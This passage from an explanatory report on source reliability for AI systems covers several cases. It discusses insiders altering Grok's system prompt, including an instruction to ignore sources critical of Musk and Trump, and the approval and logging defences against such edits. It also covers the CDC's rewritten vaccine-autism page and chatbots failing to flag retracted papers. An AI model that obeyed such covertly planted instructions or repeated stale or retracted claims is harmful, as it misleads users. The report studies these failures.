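Grok's readable prompt comes closer to a control, because xAI had chosen to leave it readable and that helped expose an alteration. But nobody was assigned to read it, and xAI evidently had no internal alarm that caught the alteration first. The May change was noticed because it was so clumsy. A user who asks about baseball and is told about South African farmers will complain, but one who asks about South Africa and gets a slanted answer may well accept it. The quick discovery is therefore weak evidence that xAI would discover a subtler change quickly.

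### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after someone other than the person who wrote it approves it. Banks have long used this rule for large payments. For a system prompt, an employee would submit the new wording and a colleague would compare it with the old. The approval would cover the hash of the new text, and the servers would load only prompts with a matching approval.

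The most important safeguard is for the servers to reject any prompt that hasn't been reviewed. xAI had a review process in May and someone got around it, which suggests that the servers would run a prompt even if no reviewer had seen it. Engineers also need a way to act quickly when a chatbot misbehaves and no reviewer is available. One solution is to let a single person restore an earlier, approved prompt but not write a new one.

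A second reader would probably have stopped the February change, since anyone who imagined that line in a headline would have seen the problem. But by Babuschkin's account the employee meant well, and a colleague just as eager to spare Musk embarrassment might have approved it. Reviewers who approve dozens of small edits a week also start to skim them, and may miss a risky edit that is only one sentence long.

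The same rule would suit an archive, which has little reason to edit a stored page. An archive does sometimes have to remove a page, for example because it contains illegal images, and a second person could confirm the reason. But if archive.today has a single operator, as some Wikipedia editors believe, the second approval would have to come from outside, perhaps from a library. An operator who hides from the FBI is unlikely to agree to that.

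### Public change logs

A public log doesn't prevent insiders from altering a record, but it lets outsiders check what they changed. GitHub shows the date of each change to a file, with the old and new wording side by side. However, the owner of a GitHub page can rewrite that history, so unless other people keep copies, it is weaker than the append-only logs in signed document packs. Wikipedia's page histories also record each change publicly, and thousands of volunteers read them.

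The log also has to cover everything that affects the answer. Grok's February instruction was in the part of the prompt for search results, so a company that published only the chatbot's general instructions would have left it out, perhaps without meaning to hide it. Ranking rules and lists of blocked sites can have the same effect, and companies rarely publish those.

A developer who builds on someone else's archive or model can do the simplest version of this by keeping a private log. The developer saves the prompt or stored page on the day of approval, fetches it again each night and has a person review any differences. This would have caught the altered name in any page on the developer's list.

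### When the owner orders the change

Both defences assume that the organisation wants to stop the change. An owner appoints the two people who must approve a change, can replace one who refuses, and can abolish the rule. The person who altered the pages at archive.today appears to be its operator, so no internal rule could have bound them.

It is harder to tell whether xAI authorised the changes to Grok. Babuschkin wrote in February 2025 that "Elon was not involved at any point", and no public evidence contradicts him. But the public has only xAI's word that it did not authorise these two changes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were adjusting its answers for political reasons. It also said that Grok often contradicted Musk, on immigration for example, which suggests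 that any such control was far from complete.

An owner may also make the change openly. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok, in a prompt the company published itself, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Nobody called the instruction unauthorised. It covered many more sources than the February instruction had, and a review process that worked perfectly would have let it through. Governments can also openly change official pages, as the CDC did with its vaccine page that November.

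Publication is still useful in such a case because it lets users decide whether to keep relying on the source. Wikipedia's editors couldn't control how archive.today was run, but they could stop linking to it, and they did, even though perhaps 104,000 citations had no other copy. Chatbot users who hear about the change can switch to a competitor much more easily. A business that has built its products on one company's model is closer to Wikipedia's position, and would do well to find out what leaving would cost before it has to leave.

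## The CDC's vaccine page after November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, later said that he had ordered the change, whereas outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's owner wanted the changes to Grok. The CDC page kept its address and publisher, so an AI system set up to prefer official health sources had no technical reason to treat it differently after the change.

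### The wording before and after

The old page began by stating that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The words "Vaccines do not cause autism" appeared below in large type, followed by a summary of the CDC's own studies. The new page, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*, begins, "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". It justifies this by saying that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism, and it accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

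The old heading, the most prominent true sentence on the page, is still there, but it has an asterisk and the text below contradicts it. In November, a note at the bottom read that the heading "has not been removed due to an agreement with the chair" of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a Republican doctor who supports vaccination. He had cast the deciding vote to advance Kennedy's nomination after securing several promises from Kennedy, including one to leave such statements on the site.

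CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, wrote the new text and told an employee in the acting director's office to post it (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). Such changes had previously gone through specialists at the CDC's centres for developmental disabilities and immunisation, but the appointees did not consult them. Kennedy told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change.

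HHS called the change a "common-sense update" that reflected its commitment to transparency and "gold standard science". Its spokesman said that studies had not definitively ruled out a link between vaccines and autism and that health agencies had dismissed research into possible biological mechanisms. On the page itself, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC also says that the old statement did not meet the requirements of the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish.

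### The evidence the new page disputes

The idea that vaccines cause autism goes back to a fraudulent and later retracted 1998 study of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Since then, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), researchers in seven countries have carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people and found no link.

The new page relies on a standard of proof that no study could meet. Researchers can't show that a vaccine has exactly no effect, only that any effect is smaller than some limit. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that those who had received the MMR vaccine developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2 per cent. Such an average could hide an effect limited to a few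 susceptible children, a possibility the CDC page raises. But the study also looked separately at children with autistic siblings or other risk factors and found no increase among them.

The CDC also objects on the page that the MMR studies are observational, because researchers followed children whose parents had already decided whether to vaccinate. A randomised trial would be stronger in principle, but it would have to leave some children unprotected against measles. In FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, psychiatry professor David Mandell drew a comparison with parachutes, which nobody tests in randomised trials either.

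The page lists seven vaccines given before a child's first birthday and says no study shows that they do not cause autism. This objection has some merit, as FactCheck.org agrees that researchers have not tested every vaccine individually. But researchers have tested the ways in which vaccines were supposed to cause autism, including a mercury-based preservative, aluminium salts and the number of vaccine ingredients, and each time they found no link.

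The treatment of aluminium is harder to defend. A Danish study published in July 2025 followed more than 1.2 million children and found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The CDC page picks out results from two of the study's 15 supplementary figures and tables, including a 67 per cent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram among children born in certain years. The study's secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 27 of those would look significant even if aluminium had no effect, and roughly half of the 27 would point towards harm.

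The page also reports that about one in two surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role. Larson (2025), a toxicologist who filed a formal complaint about the page, traced this figure to a survey that 77 of 150 parents answered. The "one in two" is therefore about 42 people. Parents' beliefs are also poor evidence of what caused their children's autism.

### Why every technical check still passed

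A browser or search tool that visited the page on 20 November would have found the CDC's usual address and a valid certificate. A list of allowed sites would have let the page through. If the CDC signed its pages, this one would have carried a valid signature. A ranking program that favours recent updates might have ranked the new version higher.

The page still had origin and integrity, two of the five properties set out at the beginning, but it had lost competence, because the specialists who used to review the text had no part in the new version. No certificate contains that information. The public learned of it only because CDC officials talked to reporters.

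The safeguards against rogue insiders would not have helped much either, because Kennedy had authority over the agency and used it openly. Several people took part in the change, so they could easily have met a rule requiring two approvals. A public log would have recorded the new wording, but the change was already public, and newspapers had compared the two versions within a day.

In response, doctors and former officials withdrew their trust from more than the one page. In Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*, a doctor said physicians could "no longer rely on the CDC website for evidence-based information". Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from the agency that August, told reporters that Kennedy seemed to be moving from "evidence-based decision making to decision-based evidence making", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Several other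 former officials limited their warning to certain subjects, including vaccine safety. Their narrower warning is probably the better guide for a curator, since the CDC publishes thousands of pages on subjects in which Kennedy has shown less interest, such as rabies and food poisoning.

### The page in 2026

In July 2026 the CDC again revised the page for political reasons. Cassidy had been withholding support from Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee for CDC director. After the agency added a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism, Cassidy called the change an act of good faith and backed Schwartz. The statement is true, but it doesn't address whether vaccines are among the causes. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, reported that the page still described the claim "vaccines do not cause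 autism" as not evidence-based.

The July revision also left in a study that had been retracted in May, as NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* pointed out. The 2010 study reported more autism among boys who received the hepatitis B vaccine. According to Larson, it included only 33 children with autism, nine of them vaccinated. According to the page, a 2014 government review found the evidence insufficient, but the study "met criteria for reliability". The publisher cited "fundamental methodological flaws" when it retracted the study.

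A copy of the CDC page stored on 5 September 2026 still has the asterisk on the heading and the claim that studies have not ruled out a link. It also mentions an HHS investigation into the causes of autism. In November, the CDC promised to add the results to the page. Kennedy originally said this research would be finished by September 2025. By August 2026 it had produced no evidence against vaccines, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). Trump nevertheless issued an order on 10 August to reduce the number of recommended childhood vaccines. The order does not mention autism, but he publicly blamed the shots for the rise in autism.

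### Asking the agency for a correction

The law that the CDC cites as its reason for the change also lets members of the public ask for corrections. Larson used it to file a complaint four days after the rewrite. In it, she responds to the page in 24 numbered points and asks the CDC to take the page down.

Most of Larson's points are sound. For instance, the page suggests that Danish data may not apply to American children because the two countries vaccinate on different schedules. She replies that Danish children get the MMR vaccine at 15 months and four years, and American children at 12 to 15 months and four to six years. But she also makes mistakes that an agency could use to dismiss the complaint. She objects that "mitochondrial disorders" is not a medical term, although it is, and she looks for the Asperger's figure in the wrong supplementary chart.

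The CDC aims to reply to requests within 60 days, but it may take much longer. In a letter of 15 May, CDC (2026) told another person who had filed on the same day as Larson that their request was still under review after almost six months. The CDC did not name the page in the letter. It took nearly 18 months to answer two older requests about different guidance. By the time CDC (2026) replied to them that April, it had changed the guidance and decided that the requests no longer applied. A chatbot's index may refresh every few weeks, so a false statement can reach many users while a complaint is under review.

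### What a chatbot would find

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot's developer has told it to prefer US government health sites. The CDC page "Autism and Vaccines" matches the question almost perfectly in either version. If the index still holds the copy from before 19 November, the chatbot gives the old answer. After the next refresh, it retrieves the new text, and the developer may not notice.

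After the rewrite, the statement that studies show no link between vaccines and autism still appeared on other pages of the CDC's site and on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) site, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). A search limited to official sites could therefore return two federal pages that contradict each other. If both are from the CDC, an instruction to "follow the CDC" does not settle which one the model should use.

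The footnote explaining the asterisk on the surviving heading is at the bottom of the page, so software that splits the text may put the two in different passages. A model could then quote "Vaccines do not cause autism", cite the CDC and give the parent the right answer, but a parent who followed the link would find a page arguing against it. An accurate summary of the whole page would represent the source better but would mislead the parent.

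Models may still give the old statement after reading the new page, because they learned it in training from years of government pages, textbooks and news articles. Later models will also have trained on the new text, along with a lot of news coverage that calls it false.

Nobody appears to have published a test of what chatbots or AI search tools told users about vaccines and autism before and after the change, so it is unknown how often the new wording has reached users. It is too late to test live tools as they were before the change, but researchers could still give a model each version of the page in turn, ask the same questions and compare the answers. They could also repeat the test with the CDC's name removed, to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the agency's reputation.

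### How much an institution's name counts

Experiments on other subjects suggest that the name would matter. *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026) gave models conflicting claims from different kinds of sources. The models tended to prefer claims from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

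*Confident but Conflicted* (June 2026) found that attaching the World Health Organization's name to false claims made four models more likely to accept them. In the July 2026 experiment with planted research documents, described earlier, AI systems also adopted false conclusions more often when they seemed to come from high-authority institutions.

Those researchers invented the link between the institution and the false claim. In the CDC's case the link is real, so a model that was better at spotting forged labels would be no safer here. Deferring to health agencies is a sensible habit for a model because they are right far more often than a random website, but it misleads the model in the rare case when an agency is wrong and most other sources are right.

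Repetition might protect users in this case, because the old statement appears on so many pages. But that protection doesn't depend on the quality of the studies. Repetition would favour a popular rumour just as much, and it would work against an agency that had corrected a widespread mistake.

### The case for following the official body

When an official source is wrong, one option for a developer who prefers such sources is to follow it anyway. An elected president appointed Kennedy, the Senate confirmed him, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, while no voter chose the staff of an AI company. If company staff can overrule the CDC on vaccines, they can overrule any health agency on anything, and users may never find out. An instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump showed how a company's employee might use that power.

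The rule is also easy to apply and to check. An outsider can compare the chatbot's answer with the agency's page, whereas "follow the evidence" leaves room for almost any answer. Language models are also unreliable judges of evidence, as the experiment with planted documents showed.

A mandate to run a health agency covers decisions, such as setting the official vaccine schedule. A chatbot asked what the CDC recommends should report that schedule correctly, even if every doctor in the country dislikes it. But whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, and Kennedy could not change the answer by ordering the CDC to change what it publishes.

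It is also not always obvious which body is the official one. In 2026 several US states sued over the CDC's revised childhood schedule. The AAP published its own, which a dozen major medical organisations endorsed, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *States sue over CDC’s overhauled vaccine schedule, fueling online debate*. The same article cites a poll from late January in which fewer than half of US adults expressed confidence in federal vaccine guidance. Parents are free to follow the AAP's schedule instead, and a chatbot that gave only the CDC's would leave out that choice. For users in Denmark or Kenya, the CDC is not the official body.

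### When official advice changes for good reason

The opposite answer is to follow the evidence and treat the CDC as one authority among many. This gives the right result on autism, where the studies and nearly all the other medical bodies agree. It is less reliable when an official body rightly changes its advice, as happened with peanuts.

In 2000 the AAP advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies to withhold peanuts until the age of three. It dropped the advice in 2008 because there was too little evidence for it. In February 2015 British researchers published a trial that randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until the age of five. Among the children who had shown no sensitivity to peanut at the start, 13.7 per cent of those who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 1.9 per cent of those who ate it.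 In January 2017 an expert panel sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health recommended giving peanut to the highest-risk infants from as early as four to six months, after an allergy test.

A system that always followed official guidance would have given the new advice from 2017, two years later than a system that read the trial properly could have. But in practice "the evidence" often means whatever most of the retrieved pages state. Many baby-care pages still told parents to wait in 2017, so a chatbot that counted sources would have wrongly overruled the panel.

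The two cases differ in why the official bodies changed their positions. A reversal is informative if the body was unlikely to make it without good evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that an official statement is right. If a careful panel is 100 times as likely to reverse a wrong statement as a right one, its reversal cuts the odds that the original statement was right to 10 to 1. Kennedy had promoted a link between vaccines and autism for years before he took office, and would probably have ordered the change whatever the studies showed. His reversal was therefore about as likely whether the original statement was right or wrong, so the odds stay near 1,000 to 1.

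The table compares four rules a developer could adopt.

| Rule | CDC page since November 2025 | Peanut advice after the 2015 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the official body | Wrong | Right from 2017 |
| Go with most of the retrieved sources | Right | Wrong until new pages outnumber old ones |
| Weigh the studies directly | Right | Right from 2015, if the system reads them well |
| Follow the official body unless it reverses itself without new evidence or its own specialists | Right | Right from 2017 |

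The last rule looks like the best of the four for now. It means accepting a two-year delay on peanuts, but it avoids having to trust a model's reading of every trial. The objection about mandates still applies, because the developer has to judge whether a reversal had proper grounds. But that judgement is narrower than deciding a medical question from scratch, and the developer can publish it with reasons for others to dispute.

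Someone has to notice the reversal before applying the rule. A nightly comparison of important pages with their approved versions would have flagged the CDC page the day it changed, and a person could then have asked who had reviewed the new text. Blocking that one page would be more proportionate than dropping the agency's whole site.

The rule would fail if an official body were wrong from the start and never changed its position, as with the peanut advice before 2008. It could also fail if a government replaced an agency's specialists with people who shared its views. The new specialists would review and sign the text, so the change would look properly made. A developer would then have to compare the agency with its counterparts abroad and with independent medical bodies.

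When a chatbot departs from an official page, it should tell the user. If asked about autism, it could say that large studies have found no link with vaccines, and that the CDC has disputed this on its website since November 2025, after the health secretary ordered a change without involving the agency's specialists. Saying only that "sources disagree" would leave a parent thinking that the question was open, even though the statement would be accurate.

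## Retracted papers and approvals that have expired

The CDC changed the text of its page but kept the same address. A journal that retracts a paper, by contrast, usually leaves the text online and withdraws its approval. An AI system with a copy of the paper therefore also needs the retraction notice, which it often doesn't have.

A retracted finding may still be true. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) lists plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes as the main causes of retraction, and only the last two necessarily cast doubt on the results. In 2018 the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a trial of the Mediterranean diet because of flaws in how some participants had been assigned to diets, and published a new analysis that reached much the same conclusion.

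Journals rarely retract a paper just because later studies fail to confirm it. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A large study across many laboratories found little support for the theory in 2016, but an AI system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistently positive results.

### How a retraction travels

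An editor retracts a paper by publishing a notice. At many journals, including Nature and the BMJ, the notice is a separate article linked to the paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). The publisher may also add "RETRACTED" to the paper's title, stamp it across the PDF, and report the change to Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that most academic papers have. Indexes such as PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science then have to update their records. A researcher interviewed by Retraction Watch (2021), a news site that tracks retractions, cited PubMed as the model to follow because it shows a prominent banner, changes the publication type and links to the notice.

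Retraction Watch also keeps its own database, and people enter the cases by hand. Its cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling it comprehensive, because a complete database would take more resources than anyone has. Every search tool, reference manager and chatbot that holds a retracted paper has to fetch the new status from one of these sources.

Databases often differ on which papers have been retracted. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science, and found conflicting records for 10,512 publications, 21 per cent of those that at least one source listed as retracted. Scopus did not mark as retracted 32 per cent of the listed items it covered, compared with 7 per cent for Crossref and 4 per cent for Web of Science. Some of the conflict comes from errors in the lists rather than missed retractions. Of 201 items the researchers checked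 by hand, 59 were retraction notices, not retracted papers. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items, and again found low agreement.

A user of Zotero, a program for managing references, described one such gap in the forum thread *Retracted articles* (2026). A publisher had marked a paper as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025, but Zotero still did not show the retraction four months later. The user suspected that Zotero checked only the Retraction Watch database, which had not recorded the change.

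A developer can also make the opposite mistake by importing the whole Retraction Watch list. The list includes corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements. In *Retracted, but still cited*, Thornhill (2026) found 2,471 DOIs on it that no journal had retracted. One belongs to a 2020 paper describing a widely used COVID-19 test. The journal only corrected that paper, but a chatbot that blocked everything on the list would exclude it.

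Human researchers miss retraction notices too. Thornhill counted 323,756 citations made after the cited paper's retraction, a third of all dated citations to retracted papers. Half of them came more than 614 days after the retraction. The share of citations made after retraction ranges from 19 to 45 per cent under counting rules that other studies have used. Some post-retraction citations criticise the paper, but Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier research that found most to be positive.

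Copies on preprint servers and personal websites may never get the retraction notice. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes a 2025 test in which Tay, a Singapore librarian, uploaded a retracted paper's PDF to several AI tools. Unless he asked about the paper's status, they summarised it without a warning, even when "RETRACTED" ran across every page. Even a warning in the title can get lost when retrieval software splits the paper into passages, unless the developer attaches the warning to each one.

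### What models learn about retractions

A model's training data may include a famous paper's abstract, news coverage of it and hundreds of approving citations, but only a few texts that mention its retraction. If the retraction comes after the training data ends, the data won't mention it.

Thelwall and colleagues tested this in September 2024 by giving GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 217 papers and asking it to grade the research. The papers had received a lot of attention online, which gave the model the best chance of having learned about their problems. It graded each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

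Before two late exclusions reduced the set to 217 papers, it included 153 that journals had retracted or withdrawn, 26 that they had retracted and replaced, and 40 with other histories, such as a correction or an expression of concern. The model had no web search, and the team did not ask about retractions in the prompt. In a follow-up, the team took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that about two-thirds of the answers were positive and only 1 per cent called the claim false.

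Asking a model directly whether a paper has been retracted helps surprisingly little. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three downloadable models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, again without web search, about 161 prominent retracted papers. All had been retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The models answered that 82 to 88 per cent of the papers had not been retracted, often on the grounds that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction.

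The models wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about intact papers. One of those 55 included an invented retraction notice that gave a journal, a volume number and a finding of plagiarism. Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, they usually got the details wrong.

In a 2025 test described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list contained 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's intact papers, but only about 4.5 per cent of those by his namesakes. The gap suggests they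 were judging papers partly by the author's reputation.

The researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later. This time some answers called a paper "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice, though a reader who did check would be better off than one who received a confident wrong answer.

### Nine tools and 15 retracted papers

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of finished products in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025 they tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three tools made for research. From Retraction Watch's records, they chose the ten most cited retracted papers and the five that journals had retracted most recently as of 23 May 2025.

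For each paper, the researchers asked five questions:

- Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
- List relevant articles on the same keywords.
- Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
- Has it been retracted?
- Why has it been retracted?

They asked each question twice, and two researchers rated each answer as right or wrong. A tool's handling of a paper counted as fully correct only if it got all five questions right.

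| Tool | Papers handled fully correctly | Papers included without warning in topic overviews | Ratings that changed when the question was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace (research) | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS (research) | 0 | 6 | 11% |
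| Consensus (research) | 0 | 6 | 25% |

In their preprint, Labenbacher and colleagues reported OpenEvidence's results separately because it is only for health professionals and covers only medicine. They found that it did well on topic overviews but handled only 2 of 13 papers fully correctly.

The strict scoring counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. This is reasonable, since many sound papers are heavily criticized. Requiring five right answers per paper also makes the scores look low. A tool that answered 85 per cent of individual questions correctly, with random errors, would pass on only 44 per cent of the papers.

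With 15 papers, small differences between tools, such as the one-paper gap between ChatGPT 5 and Claude, mean little. If the papers were a random sample, ChatGPT 5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 79 per cent. The three research tools' zeros are harder to explain by chance, because by the same calculation each one's true rate would be at most about 22 per cent.

In the topic overviews, a tool also got credit for leaving out the retracted paper, whether it had recognised the retraction, preferred a better paper, or didn't have the paper in its database. To find out how often tools miss a paper, the researchers later added a comparison group of intact papers. The tools found the right one in up to 90 per cent of cases, but these were newer versions than those tested earlier.

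Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools performed poorly because several rely on their own databases, which don't regularly incorporate updates from PubMed or publishers. They could not test this explanation, but what happened at Consensus supports it.

### Tools that now use retraction data

In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version of Consensus, so the zero they reported for it may already have been out of date when they published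 it the following May.

The questions came from a study of ChatGPT by Weikuan Gu and colleagues, and accounts of that study differ. According to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT's answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues write that ChatGPT cited retracted studies without acknowledging the retraction in over 70 per cent of prompts. The two figures may measure different things.

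AI tools can miss a retraction even when they have the data. Tay tried a range of tools on a well-known retracted paper about mentoring in science, and on another whose retraction had attracted almost no comment. Ai2 ScholarQA described the first retraction but missed the second, probably because it drew on other papers' criticism of the first. Undermind missed the first, which lacked the word "RETRACTED" in its recorded title, and caught the second, which had it. scite and Primo had correctly flagged records but still summarised a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction.

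Scopus AI leaves retracted papers out of its answers, and Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, says its AI research assistant does the same. Tay recommends this as the default, and it suits someone collecting evidence for a review. But a parent who asks about the 1998 paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism needs to hear that the journal retracted it, and a tool that can't retrieve the paper may not be able to explain this. For general chatbots, Labenbacher and colleagues therefore prefer a clear label to exclusion. Ordinary software could add the label to each citation, so that it would appear even if the language model left it out.

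Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test of the models on sale in late 2026. The newest evidence is two examples from October, in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026). When McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, it recommended a paper that its journal had retracted in 2017. For a question about the immune system, it offered as the "one authoritative citation" a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data. They don't give the model's version or say how many questions they tried, so the examples show that the failure still occurs but not how often.

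### Approvals that lapse by themselves

A retraction works only for those who learn of it. Nikon's withdrawal of its camera certificates had the same weakness, because many checking programs never looked for it. An approval with an expiry date doesn't depend on such notice, because every copy can include the date and the approval lapses unless someone renews it.

Companies use this method for their internal knowledge bases, the policies and instructions that staff and AI assistants consult. In the system sold by Guru, an American software company, each entry is a "card" with a named verifier, who can be a person or a team. The verifier can set a review interval of 30 days to a year. When the interval runs out, the card's label changes from verified to unverified and the verifier gets a reminder. The card also becomes unverified if someone other than the verifier edits it.

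This description comes from Guru's own documentation, which explains how the product should work but does not measure how well customers keep up with verification. A lapsed card stays in the collection, and an AI assistant can still use it in answers unless the company limits the assistant to verified content. That limit can also exclude accurate cards, because a card that is a day overdue is nearly as likely to be right as it was the day before.

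Guru has also moved away from expiry dates. In an older guide, with screenshots from 2016, Guru told authors to choose a verification frequency for every new card. In collections created after January 2026, new cards start out verified and the default interval is "Does not expire". Guru recommends that setting for most content and leaves routine checks to its AI agents.

By default, those agents can add a verified label but not remove one. One of the example rules verifies any content that received at least five thumbs-up in the past month. Thumbs-up are weak evidence that a fact such as a refund deadline is correct, because most people who ask about the deadline don't know it and will also like a clear but outdated answer. Under these defaults, a card can stay verified for years without anyone rereading it.

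Guru's *What is Verification?* justifies the automation by stating that manual checks typically reach only 8 to 12 per cent of an organisation's content. Guru gives no source for the figure and sells the automated alternative, but most companies plausibly do fall behind. If a company has 5,000 cards and a careful check takes ten minutes, checking every card once a year would take 833 hours, or roughly half of one employee's working year. Checking them every quarter would take two full-time employees.

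### How many verified items are out of date

Even if reviewers meet every deadline, some verified items will be wrong, because facts change between checks. Suppose facts go out of date at a steady rate r per year, and a reviewer rechecks each item every T years and corrects whatever has changed. An item that was right at its last check will be out of date t years later with probability 1 − e^(−rt). The average of this probability over the whole interval is the share of items that are outdated but still marked as verified:

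outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

For short intervals this is close to rT/2, because the average item is half an interval past its last check. At r = 0.1, about 9.5 per cent of facts go out of date within a year. The table gives the outdated share for that rate, a slower one and a faster one.

| Time between checks | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
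| 1 year | 1.0% | 4.8% | 21.3% |
| 3 years | 2.9% | 13.6% | 48.2% |
| 10 years | 9.4% | 36.8% | 80.1% |

A company can estimate r from its own reviews. If reviewers have to correct 9.5 per cent of cards at a yearly check, r is about 0.1. The rate will differ between subjects, so if reviewers use a single interval for the whole collection, they will check the office address too often and the price list too rarely. For a fixed number of checks, the share of outdated cards is lowest when the interval is proportional to 1/√r, at least while the intervals are short. A fact that changes four times as fast should therefore get twice as many checks.

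In *How does your team keep up with Card verification?*, Frei (2022) gives Guru's users a similar but simpler rule. They should lengthen the interval between checks if nothing has changed since the last one, and shorten it if a lot has.

The formula counts every card equally, but an AI assistant uses some cards hundreds of times a day and others never. The share of outdated answers could therefore be much higher or lower than the share of outdated cards. The formula also assumes that reviewers find every change.

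### Renewing without reading

A reviewer can also renew an approval without reading the text. Guru's *Verification* advertises that verifiers can confirm a card "with one click", and the click doesn't show whether they read the card.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but there is some evidence that people avoid the reminders. In the forum thread *verification Intervals on cards* (surya main acc, 2024), a user called Ashley Gordon described setting the expiry date about ten years ahead for content imported from another system, because the team did not want to maintain its verification in Guru. That may be sensible if someone checks the original, but Guru still labels the copy as verified. One answer on Guru's feature page gives the latest possible date as the year 9999, while another gives the limit as ten years.

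The formula can be extended to allow for careless renewals. Let q be the chance that a reviewer really checks an item when renewing it, independently each time. The outdated share becomes

1 − q(1 − x) / (rT(1 − (1 − q)x)), where x = e^(−rT)

With r = 0.1 and yearly renewals, the share is 4.8 per cent if reviewers read every item, 13.1 per cent if they read half of them, and 26.0 per cent if they read a quarter. A company that skips half of its yearly checks therefore does about as badly as one that checks everything every three years, but its labels all show a date from the past year. Those dates would mislead an AI system that ranked sources by how recently someone had verified them.

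A company could estimate q by putting deliberate errors into a few cards due for review, keeping those cards out of search, and counting how many the reviewers approve. It could also ask reviewers to record what they compared each card with, such as the current contract or price list. This would slow each renewal, and a reviewer could still copy last year's entry, but a later auditor would have a record to check.

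## Election information in 2026 and reliance on a few suppliers

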